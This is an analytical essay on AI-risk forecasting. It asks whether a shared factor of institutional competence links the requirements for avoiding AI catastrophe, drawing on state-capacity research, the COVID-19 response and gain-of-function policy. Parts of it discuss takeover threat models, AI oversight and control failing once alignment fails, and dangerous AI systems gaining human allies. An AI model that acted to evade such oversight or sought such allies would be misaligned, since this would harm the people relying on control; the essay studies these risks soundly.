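Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of this by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

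The lowest figure is hard to believe if competence is a common factor. It assumes that people would still have a 90% chance of catching and stopping dangerous AI in a world that had already failed both to ban it and to align it. Those failures would be evidence that the world was not very competent. Cappelen and colleagues also reject such optimism, but their reason is that each way of surviving faces serious obstacles, which they describe as structurally independent.

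In the five-requirement example, a shared cause could raise the risk of destruction from 6% to 15%. This calculation keeps scientific barriers at 50%, since they depend mostly on nature, and has the other three depend on competence as before. Each still has a 50% chance when considered alone.

Grossi also gets a higher risk, by a different route. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. If half the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, that half disappears when alignment fails, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If some other methods depend on a ban, it rises to 10.4%. Grossi gets these numbers by dividing the probability evenly between possibilities, and admits that this principle is controversial. The original 50% was also already supposed to be the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed.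 Grossi therefore shows how easily someone could put the wrong number into the formula, not that the formula is wrong.

Efforts at one kind of safety can also undermine another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an alarming accident leads to an attempted ban and research funding dries up, but somebody still builds powerful AI, with outdated methods for controlling it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine the reverse, where a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels much need for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Effects like these could partly cancel the correlation that comes from competence.

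Restraint can be either an alternative to alignment or a step that must succeed along with it, depending on its purpose. A permanent ban could replace alignment, but a pause that gives researchers more time is useful only if they then succeed. Alignment itself largely requires a series of successes, if Soares is right that researchers must notice every lethal problem in time to solve it. A ban does too, since according to Cappelen and colleagues, decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, and then coordinate.

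The most realistic model probably has a few alternative routes, each with several requirements. Suppose there are two routes, one needing three of the five requirements and the other needing the remaining two, and either route is enough.

| What a good outcome takes | Chance if independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five requirements | 3% | 31% |
| Either the set of three or the set of two | 34% | 42% |
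| Any one requirement | 97% | 80% |

When the requirements are independent, the odds depend overwhelmingly on how the requirements combine. A strong common factor makes this matter less, though the difference between 31% and 80% is still large.

Any such list may also be incomplete. In a commentary on the four ways of surviving, Dung points out that leaving out a way of surviving makes destruction look too likely, so the estimate is an upper limit. For example, the list omits the possibility that many powerful AI systems with conflicting aims might keep one another in check. Listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower limit, and Dung recommends using both. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and are happy to add a fifth way of surviving, but doubt that their method exaggerates the risk by much. Leaving a requirement off a list of requirements has the opposite effect,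 making a good outcome look too likely.

### Does competence put a floor under the odds?

Soares thought his estimate could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. In the example, the chance of high competence is 40%, but the chance of meeting every requirement is 31% with five requirements, 14% with twenty and 3% with fifty. Even a highly competent world is likely to fail at least once if it faces enough tests, and it may face many if, say, every developer has to avoid disaster separately.

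The floor holds only if a competent world almost never fails a requirement. If it had a 99.9% chance of meeting each one, the overall chance of meeting twenty of them would be 39%, close to the full 40%. Soares could also define competence as the ability to meet every requirement on the list. The claim would then be true by definition, but each new requirement would make competence less likely and lower the floor.

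Still, Soares is right that a long list of requirements lowers the odds of success less when the requirements are correlated. With twenty independent requirements at 50% each, the chance of meeting all of them would be about one in a million, compared with 14% in the example.

A longer list may also just describe the same problem in more detail. Suppose a competent world has a 95% chance of solving alignment, and somebody divides alignment into ten smaller problems. For the total to stay at 95%, each smaller problem must have about a 99.5% chance of being solved. If they give each one 95% instead, their estimate for alignment falls to 60%, though they have learned nothing new about it.

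Long timescales are a more serious problem for the floor. Cappelen and colleagues argue that over thousands of years, small risks build up unless they are perfectly correlated. A civilization with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. It might keep making itself safer, but they expect new AI abilities to occasionally outpace existing safety methods.

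Soares also mentions a second, more reliable lower limit on the odds. Humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by making working computer copies of human brains before anyone builds AGI. If this route had a 5% chance of leading to a good outcome, the total chance of a good outcome would be at least 5%, however many requirements there were for aligning AGI. But Soares is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, and copying brains has its own dangers.

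### Competence, difficulty and our own uncertainty

You could replace "high competence" with "an easy problem" in the example without changing the numbers. As in Lintz's interpretability example, an easy problem would make the requirements tend to be met together, even if institutions were no better than usual.

But the practical implications differ, because competence is much more "up to us", as Carlsmith puts it. If most of the correlation comes from competence, reforming institutions could improve the odds on every requirement. If most of it comes from difficulty, we can learn through research whether the problem is easy or hard, but we can't make it easier. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and objects to plans that work only if it isn't.

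Our uncertainty is a further source of correlation. The world has one actual level of competence, and the 40% in the example reflects our uncertainty about it. If we knew that competence was high, the chance of meeting all five requirements would be 77%, and meeting one would not change the odds of meeting the next. If we knew it was low, the chance would be 0.03%. Two people who agree completely about how the requirements fit together could therefore still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the level of competence.

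Forecasters can also repeat the same mistake across requirements. Someone who is too pessimistic about institutions in general will probably underestimate the chance of meeting each requirement, and multiplying the estimates compounds the error. Checking each estimate separately may not help, because the same bias could affect every check.

We can't easily separate competence from difficulty by looking at AI alone. If early systems behave well, their developers may be careful or the task may be easy. Ord considers a similar question about natural disasters in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. That is slightly reassuring about the dangers we create ourselves if we survived partly because we are resilient, but not at all if we survived because large asteroids seldom hit the Earth.

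Evidence from other fields can help separate low competence from technical difficulty. The technical difficulty of alignment has no effect on how well a government handles a pandemic, so a bad response can't be a sign that alignment is hard. If a competent government could have handled the pandemic, the bad response is a sign of low competence, which would also lower the odds for AI if competence carries over between fields.

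## One general competence or many separate ones

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was partly responsible. The common-factor argument is a similar claim about institutions. If they have a general factor, a country's scores on many different tasks, such as collecting taxes, running courts and stopping epidemics, will rise and fall together, and one number will predict much of how well it does each.

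In the simplest model, the score of country *i* on task *k* is

score = *cₖ* + *λₖgᵢ* + *eᵢₖ*

Here *gᵢ* is the country's general competence, *λₖ* is how much the task depends on it, *cₖ* is how easy the task is for everyone, and *eᵢₖ* is everything else, such as luck or an unusually good director. If you measure scores and competence in standard deviations, *λₖ* is the correlation between them, and scores on any two tasks should correlate at the product of the tasks' *λ*s. For example, scores on tasks with *λ*s of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

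Strong correlations between tasks that share no staff, budget or judges would be good evidence for a general factor. The evidence would be stronger if a score calculated from some tasks predicted the results of new ones. The evidence would count against a general factor if tasks fell into separate clusters that hardly correlated with each other, or if countries often managed hard tasks while failing at easy ones.

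### Measuring the capacity of states

Political scientists have looked for such a factor in governments. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) described three kinds of state capacity that seemed likely to be distinct: raising revenue, keeping order by force, and administering policy and services. They collected 21 indicators, covering up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015, and fitted the model above with one, two and three general dimensions.

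The method starts several searches from different points, which should all reach the same answer. Only the model with one dimension did so consistently. Its score has a correlation of 0.83 with the quality of a country's statistics, 0.77 with ratings of law and order, and 0.66 with tax revenue as a share of the economy. Police numbers have almost no correlation with it (0.03), perhaps because weak governments hire more police to compensate.

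This is the best evidence for something like Carlsmith's backdrop capacity, but it has limits. The data weren't enough to identify a second dimension, but one could still exist. The single score also explains only about a third of the variation in the share of taxes that comes from income tax (a correlation of 0.57).

The number of dimensions also depends on what goes into the analysis. Drumm's undergraduate thesis, *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air* (2015), analysed four widely used governance indexes and found four factors. One was effectiveness at carrying out policy, and another was "political gumption", a government's responsiveness and resourcefulness in trying to satisfy its citizens. The other two concerned the pressures on a state from inside and outside. An undergraduate thesis deserves modest weight, but the difference between wanting to act and being able to act matters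 a great deal for AI.

Hanson and Sigman measured only the ability to act. They left out results such as school enrolment, which depend on political priorities, to avoid confusing a government that can't do something with one that has chosen not to. For the common-factor argument, institutional competence must also include noticing a danger, judging it and deciding what to do. A state could score high on their measure and still carry out a foolish AI policy.

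The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that capacities grow together because investments in one part of the state "reinforce the motives to invest in the other" (quoted in Hanson and Sigman). Good courts help the economy grow, and a government that can collect taxes gets a share of that growth, so it has more reason to improve its courts. A better tax office, in turn, brings in more money when the economy is larger.

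On this account the capacities support one another, and no single competence has to cause them all. A new task will join the cluster only if it has similar links to the rest. Some requirements for safe AI probably have such links, since tax revenue can pay for an agency that tests AI models and a good civil service can staff it. Restraint is much more weakly linked to these capacities, because money and skilled officials would also help a state build dangerous AI faster.

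### Do the scores measure governments or reputations?

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators have even higher correlations. They rate more than 200 economies on six aspects of governance:

- voice and accountability
- political stability
- government effectiveness
- regulatory quality
- the rule of law
- control of corruption

According to Seoul National University's *PCA of WGI*, correlations between pairs of the six Worldwide Governance Indicators ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 from 1996 to 2020, and a single component accounted for 85% of the variation in all six.

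The indicators combine the opinions of experts, companies and households, so the correlations may partly reflect reputation. An analyst who thinks Denmark is well run may give it high marks for everything, including things the analyst knows little about. Langbein and Knack (2008), in *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology*, tested whether the six indexes measure different things. They concluded that the indexes don't usefully distinguish between aspects of governance, and that each merely reflects how people perceive the quality of governance in general.

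*Response to “The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None”* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2010), by the indicators' creators, answers a journal article's version of this critique with some scorn, comparing it to a lesson in introductory statistics. People with more education earn more, perhaps because education teaches useful skills, or perhaps because clever people both study longer and earn more. The correlation fits both explanations equally well, but that doesn't make the data on schooling and earnings meaningless. In the same way, a lack of democratic accountability might cause corruption, or some unobserved quality of government might cause both.

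A high correlation can't show that competence is a single general factor, because the same correlation could appear if different parts of government affected one another. The two explanations have different implications for reform. If accountability reduces corruption, a country that improves accountability should see corruption fall. If both depend on a common underlying factor, improving accountability alone may not reduce corruption.

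Some of the correlation also comes from how the World Bank builds the indicators, since many organizations supply ratings for several of the six. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe a revision that lets one survey question count toward two indicators, and acknowledge that this mechanically raises the correlations. This is one reason the World Bank doesn't combine the six into a single index.

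Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, looked for signs that raters make the same mistakes. They compared expert ratings from four commercial firms with two surveys of business executives. If the experts copied one another or shared prejudices, their ratings should agree with each other more than with the executives' answers. The ratings did not show this pattern for five of the six indicators, and they showed little sign of converging over time.

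This eases the worry that experts copy each other, but it does much less to ease the worry about reputation. Executives and experts read the same news and know which countries are rich, so both groups could share a general impression. The test also compares different raters' views of the same aspect of governance, whereas the worry about Denmark is that one rater's general impression affects the marks for every aspect. Kaufmann and Kraay accept that nobody can directly separate true governance from shared error, because neither is observed.

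Measures that don't rely on anyone's opinion are more helpful. In one experiment, researchers posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to send them back. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. Hanson and Sigman found that, at the same level of income per person, a country one point (roughly a standard deviation) higher on their capacity score returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them 69 days sooner.

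Their score also correlates strongly with how accurately people report their ages in a census. Where the state gives people little reason to know their exact age, many choose a number that ends in zero or five. The score uses neither the census ages nor the post office results, so at least some of the general factor must be real. But returning letters and keeping records are routine work that governments have done for generations, unlike controlling a new and dangerous technology.

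### Effective agencies in weak states

National averages can hide large differences between a country's organizations. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell compared organizations within the Ghanaian state and found that some performed exceptionally well while others performed badly. The Kellogg Institute notes that McDonnell also drew on briefer cases from the nineteenth-century United States, early twentieth-century China, mid-twentieth-century Kenya, and early twenty-first-century Nigeria.

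McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* attributes these pockets to how a poor state distributes its few skilled people and other scarce resources. They achieve little if the state scatters them across every ministry, but if enough of them end up in the same place, they can create an effective organization inside an ineffective government. According to the abstract of McDonnell's earlier article, quoted in the blog post *Patchwork Leviathans?*, these organizations follow practices inconsistent with those of the institutions around them. They also work differently from successful agencies in the West.

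McDonnell's cases show that an agency can perform better than its country's low score would suggest. McDonnell chose them because they were exceptional, so they aren't evidence of how common such agencies are.

Averaging can make national scores correlate strongly even when agencies in the same country differ a lot. Suppose an agency's performance is the sum of a national part, which every agency in the country shares, and a part of its own, and that the two parts vary equally. Across countries, the performance of any two agencies, say the tax office and the drug regulator, will correlate at 0.5. If the score for one aspect of governance is the average of ten agencies, and the score for a second aspect is the average of ten others, the agencies' own parts largely cancel out and the two scores correlate at 0.91.

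The Worldwide Governance Indicators are broad averages of this kind, so they can correlate highly with each other even if the link between any two particular organizations is much weaker. The weaker link is probably the relevant one for AI, because a handful of companies, regulators and ministries will make most of the important decisions, and their individual strengths and weaknesses won't average out.

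### Why a ranking doesn't settle the question

Even a perfect general factor would only rank countries. The top-ranked country might still not be good enough to handle advanced AI, just as the best swimmer in a school might not be able to swim the English Channel.

Until recently, the Worldwide Governance Indicators used a purely relative scale, with the world average set to zero every year. If every government had become twice as competent, the average score would have stayed the same. Kaufmann and Kraay found no significant trend in the underlying sources, so the fixed average probably concealed little change. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 revision that lets the average change and adds a scale from 0 to 100. That scale is based on benchmark countries, so a high score still means that a country does well by the standards of other countries.

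The correlations also come from comparing countries as different as Singapore and Somalia. The few countries that build the most capable AI probably differ much less from one another, and correlations usually shrink when the range is narrower. If countries all have honest courts and working tax offices, other factors could explain why some regulate AI better than others.

A ranking also doesn't show that a country is equally good at everything. The United States had the top score for pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, but that did not guarantee a good response. In the model at the start of this section, a country's general competence is a single number at any given time, so differences in its performance across fields come from how hard each task is, how much each task depends on general competence, and the "everything else" term. Someone who already knows how competent the American government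 is in general can learn more about its handling of AI only by looking at what is particular to AI.

### Failing at the easier task

After COVID-19, Nate Soares advised people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. In 2022 he argued that if governments could not even agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, there was little hope that they would coordinate on AI. He thought the ban should be easier because only a few researchers wanted to do the virus work, whereas enormous economic forces were pushing AI forward.

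Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts about AI, replied with what he said was the only workable counterargument he had heard, that governments are large and varied, so one can be competent at a task and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. A failure on pandemics would then leave some hope for AI, perhaps 10%. He added that COVID-19 was one example and not overwhelming evidence. He wanted someone to find the three best cases of governments acting sensibly on problems like AI, and tentatively suggested the ban on biological weapons and the effort to fix the Y2K computer bug.

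Kokotajlo's point is consistent with a fairly strong general factor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the national part and each agency's own part vary equally, and that one task is harder than another by one standard deviation of the agencies' own part. A government would still do better on the harder task about a quarter of the time, so one such reversal is weak evidence against a general factor. One failure on an easy task is also only moderate evidence of failure elsewhere. If a country's health agency is two points below the world average, the best guess for its AI regulator is one point below.

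Other readers suggested more successes, including the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. One recalled that Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had concluded that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs. If low demand explains these successes, they give little reason to expect similar success with AI, which many companies and governments badly want.

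Sandberg's rule, which we know only from another person's recollection, doesn't explain the failure to ban gain-of-function research. Soares says very few people wanted the research, so it should have been easy to ban. Perhaps those few had unusual influence over the agencies that funded it, or perhaps hardly anyone with power cared enough to stop them. Either would be a failure of incentives in one part of government, of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and would not necessarily recur with AI.

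Another reader offered the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an exception in the other direction, since many states had strong reasons to want them. The reply was that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had the power to press the smaller states that relied on them for protection. The slow spread still counts as a success, and this explanation suggests watching whether the strongest states come to see a dangerous AI system as a threat to themselves, whoever builds it.

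One contributor to the discussion accepted that governments might have a "general factor of sanity" but thought that any particular government's competence still varied tremendously between tasks. Governments tend to be better at things they already know how to do, such as subsidizing computing, imposing sanctions or breaking up large companies. This would help only if AI safety requires similar measures, and subsidizing computing might instead speed up the AI race.

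The people in this exchange mostly judged difficulty by intuition, which makes the question hard to settle because we tend to call a task easy once somebody has done it. Testing Kokotajlo's claim properly would require rating each task's difficulty before knowing the outcome and counting failures as carefully as successes, which nobody in the discussion had done.

### When a past case tells us about AI

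Jonah Sinick had begun to choose cases more carefully in 2013, when MIRI asked him to examine how policy-makers had handled past events resembling the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a case informative and applies them to the 2008 financial crisis.

| Feature of AGI to look for in a past case | The 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|
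| It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes, since a financial crisis is almost by definition unexpected |
| The world may have very little experience with it | Weak match, because earlier crises differed mostly in degree |
| A good outcome may require difficult global coordination | Partial match, because the coordination needed was difficult but mainly national |
| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Unclear |
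| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partial match, because their reputations were at risk but not their lives |
| Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone | Smaller in scale, but closer than the other cases examined in this first round |

Sinick concluded that the decisions before the crisis were a small but significant challenge to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, an American regulator. Some risks belonged to no existing agency, so everyone could assume that someone else was responsible for them.

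Both failures could easily recur with AI. A person who thinks the danger is small has little reason to take on work that isn't officially theirs, even if they agree that someone should do it. But Sinick's investigation was brief and relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The case also came to mind because it went wrong. A fair sample would have to include crises that regulators quietly prevented, which are harder to find.

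The six features rule out several popular comparisons. Climate change is a weak match because its worst effects will mostly fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal reason to act. Global cooperation eradicated smallpox, but the disease had been around for thousands of years. Sinick also looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, where he found many bad decisions.

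Anyone who uses such a list assumes that competence is at least partly specific to the task. If it were completely general, a government's record on potholes would be as informative as its record on financial crises. Evidence on states suggests that competence carries over only partly between tasks, so past cases that more closely resemble AI should count for more.

Sandberg's rule suggests a seventh feature for the list, which is whether many people profit from the dangerous activity while it lasts. The 2008 crisis also had this feature, since banks made money on bad mortgages for years and some of the people most responsible took home large bonuses. In this respect, the crisis resembles the AI industry more closely than any of the successful bans do.

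## What the COVID-19 response shows

People who doubt that governments will handle AI well often point to the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts had warned of something like it for years, and nearly every government had to respond at once, so their responses are unusually easy to compare. Some governments failed badly at simple tasks, but several of those also helped scientists produce working vaccines faster than almost anyone had thought possible.

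### Tests, masks and lockdowns

Scientists in China released the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and within a week the World Health Organization (WHO) was sharing a German laboratory's test for it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and began sending out kits in early February. Many state laboratories found that one component gave a positive signal even when the sample contained no virus. The CDC later blamed contamination and a design flaw.

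Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but the emergency declaration had made the rules stricter. A university laboratory that could normally use a test it had developed itself now needed the FDA's authorization first. In Seattle, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu had nasal swabs from a flu study and asked to test them for the coronavirus, but officials refused. Chu's team tested some anyway in late February and soon found a local teenager with the virus. The FDA relaxed its rule on 29 February. By then the CDC had tested a few hundred people, while South Korea, which confirmed its first case at almost the same time as the United States, had tested tens of thousands. Yudkowsky's account of bad incentives fits this well, since officials will get the blame for approving a faulty test but usually not for delaying a good one.

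The same day the FDA relaxed its rule, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks. He said that masks didn't protect ordinary people, but also that health workers needed them. The CDC reversed this advice five weeks later, and the WHO waited until June to recommend masks widely. The advice against buying masks was partly due to a shortage. The government had distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. In March 2020, officials said the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic.

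Britain's failures are unusually well documented because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, could compel witnesses and documents. It reported in 2024 that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Its second report, in November 2025, called the government's response "too little, too late" and February 2020 a lost month. The lockdown began on 23 March. According to modelling that the Inquiry cites, starting it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total, though that number depends on the model. More damagingly, the Inquiry found that ministers repeated many of their mistakes in the autumn, when they could no longer claim ignorance.

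The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, nearly three times the 5.4 million deaths that countries attributed to the virus. Incompetence caused only some of these excess deaths, and we have to look at places that did better to judge how many.

### Low deaths and fast vaccines

By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan, 25 in New Zealand, 35 in Vietnam and about 350,000 in the United States. At Taiwan's rate, the American total would have been about 100. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, which helped, but Vietnam is much poorer and has a long land border with China. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea could approve private tests quickly because it had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

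Vaccine development went extraordinarily well. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after the virus's genome came out, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. On 2 December, Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech that had prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in a large trial. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

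The US programme Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, spent more than $10 billion to speed up vaccine development and production. Normally a company waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most vaccines fail. The government paid several companies to manufacture doses during the trials, and accepted that it might have to throw them away. Pfizer declined development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked. Distribution went less smoothly, and officials who had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December managed about 3 million.

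Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues published a much lower estimate of about 2.5 million deaths prevented by the end of 2024, partly because they assumed the virus was less deadly. Even the lower estimate would make the vaccines one of the most valuable things governments have paid for in decades.

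The COVID-19 vaccines succeeded partly because the problem was easier than it might have been. The coronavirus's spike protein turned out to be an easy target, whereas HIV still has no vaccine after 40 years of work. Researchers had also already learned from work on MERS how to hold a spike protein in the right shape. The vaccines are evidence of competence, but a similar effort could still fail on a harder problem, and nobody knows yet whether alignment is one.

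### What preparedness scores missed

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

A 2022 study in The Lancet examined whether preparedness scores had predicted infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Because many countries missed most of their infections, the researchers estimated the true number. They also adjusted for things governments couldn't control, such as the season and the age of the population, since the virus is far deadlier to old people. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died.

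Trust was a better predictor of infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. The researchers calculated that, if trust was the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. But trust may partly result from living in a well-run country, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

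In 2023, some of the people behind the Global Health Security Index responded with their own study, which found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age. They had a stake in the result, but excess deaths are arguably a better measure than estimated infections, so the question isn't settled. Even so, the scores poorly predicted how the two top-ranked countries would fare.

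This is evidence against a strong general factor. If one competence governed everything, a country's expert assessments, laboratories and emergency plans should have predicted fairly well how it coped. But corruption did predict infections, and it correlates closely with the World Bank's other measures of governance. A general factor may well have helped countries cope, and the preparedness scores may have mostly measured what governments had on paper.

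Differences within countries are harder to reconcile with a strong general factor. The United States botched a fairly routine diagnostic test and then excelled at vaccines. Britain locked down late, but its hospitals ran a huge trial that showed by June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. Hong Kong recorded only about 200 deaths in the first two years, but it failed to persuade most of its oldest residents to get vaccinated, and more than 9,000 people died within a few months when Omicron arrived in 2022. General competence can't have changed much in any of these places between the failure and the success.

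The successes, such as vaccines and drug trials, required a few expert organizations, a lot of money and a clear test of whether the vaccine or drug worked. Stopping the virus early required officials to act before they were certain and then millions of people to cooperate, which is probably why trust mattered. Alignment research looks more like developing a vaccine, but it has no test as clear as a vaccine trial. Restraint in AI development looks more like stopping the virus early, though it depends on trust between a small number of companies and governments rather than between millions of citizens.

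### Krakovna, Shah and Dai on what follows for AI

In May 2020, during the first wave, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. Paul Christiano had defined it as economic output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Many people find this reassuring because it should give institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem.

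Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. They had learned from SARS, but the lessons didn't carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time had to act before there was agreement and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, and concluded that without more competent institutions a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

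Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment, agreed that the response had been worse than it could have been, but saw three important differences:

- The pandemic created many new problems, for instance in supply chains. Shah expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems became more powerful.
- Most institutions acted within about two months. That was too slow for a virus but would be plenty if decisions about AI could take years, although AI might never cause the kind of crisis that speeds decisions up.
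- The aim in alignment is to prevent failures in powerful systems by studying weaker ones. The pandemic equivalent would be whatever people could have done before they knew about this particular virus, and Shah wasn't sure that civilization had done badly at that.

A reader posting as Raemon disputed the first difference, replying that the worst failures had been at problems everybody understood, so there was no need to blame new ones. Shah agreed and amended the comment to say so, but kept the other two points. Krakovna also disputed the third, arguing that people can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security. Shah accepted this, but thought nobody could hope to eliminate pandemics with current technology.

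Another reader thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus came out of nowhere while AI would visibly be doing useful work for years. Krakovna's answer was to split the case in two. How governments reacted in 2020 tells us about an AI transition lasting months, while how well they had prepared over the previous decade tells us about a slow one. I find this the most useful idea in the exchange, as it separates the two questions that

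 the word "response" runs together. On preparation, rich countries did poorly despite SARS, swine flu and Ebola, and this supports Krakovna.

Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, was more pessimistic than Krakovna, whose pessimism was conditional on institutions not improving. Dai expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, with dangerous systems finding human allies who would block an effective response. Dai therefore thought that better institutions would require major reforms of democracy, and that somebody would already have made those reforms if there were easy ways to do so. The pandemic hadn't changed Dai's overall view much, because Dai was already pessimistic, and Krakovna also called it a minor update.

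After Omicron appeared, Krakovna added more examples. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas. Several countries banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading inside them. People had taken a long time to agree that the virus spreads through the air, and were still disinfecting surfaces to little purpose. But governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers like those they have already faced.

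New Zealand could protect its own people from COVID-19 by closing its borders, whatever other governments did, but a cautious AI company can't protect anybody from a rival's uncontrolled system. This difference got too little attention when a commenter compared cautious AI companies to New Zealand and Singapore, and reckless ones to the countries that did badly. In the pandemic, having a few competent countries was much better than having none, but with AI the least careful developer could decide the outcome.

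Shah had a more basic reason for hope. He thought people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible, and on that basis alone he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%. His argument depends on people showing restraint, which governments have had a chance to do with one dangerous kind of biological research.

### Gain-of-function research as a test

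The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain-of-function research covers a broad area. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. Krakovna thought the mere possibility of a laboratory leak should have been a warning about this work, but saw no significant new effort to ban it.

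Soares thought that governments that couldn't ban even this research were unlikely to coordinate on AI. Much of the work depended on public money, so governments could stop it by withdrawing that money, and they had just lived through a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions. Yet he wrote in 2022 that his allies' "valiant effort" had achieved "approximately nothing". Some of them hoped that their advisers would have more influence once they were older and more senior. Soares had some sympathy for this, but asked why the voices of reason should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

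Soares's critics had two good replies. One was that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so two years of failure didn't prove much. The other was that governments have acted strongly on some threats, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that their response depends a lot on particulars such as whether the danger could reach the decision-makers themselves. A defender of Soares answered that Soares wasn't claiming governments never get anything right, and that the pandemic had been a rare chance to see whether good advice could make a government perform far better than usual, which it hadn't done.

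Reform had begun before the pandemic took hold. A US advisory board started discussing stricter oversight in January 2020 but, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times, paused the work to focus on pandemic research. The board made its proposals three years later. In May 2024 the White House issued rules that would send more experiments to special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier draft.

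President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China. According to Reason (2025), the order also had the health department suspend existing experiments until a permanent policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but officials took more than 14 months.

The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are synthetic microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.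 If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent board must review it first. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such research.

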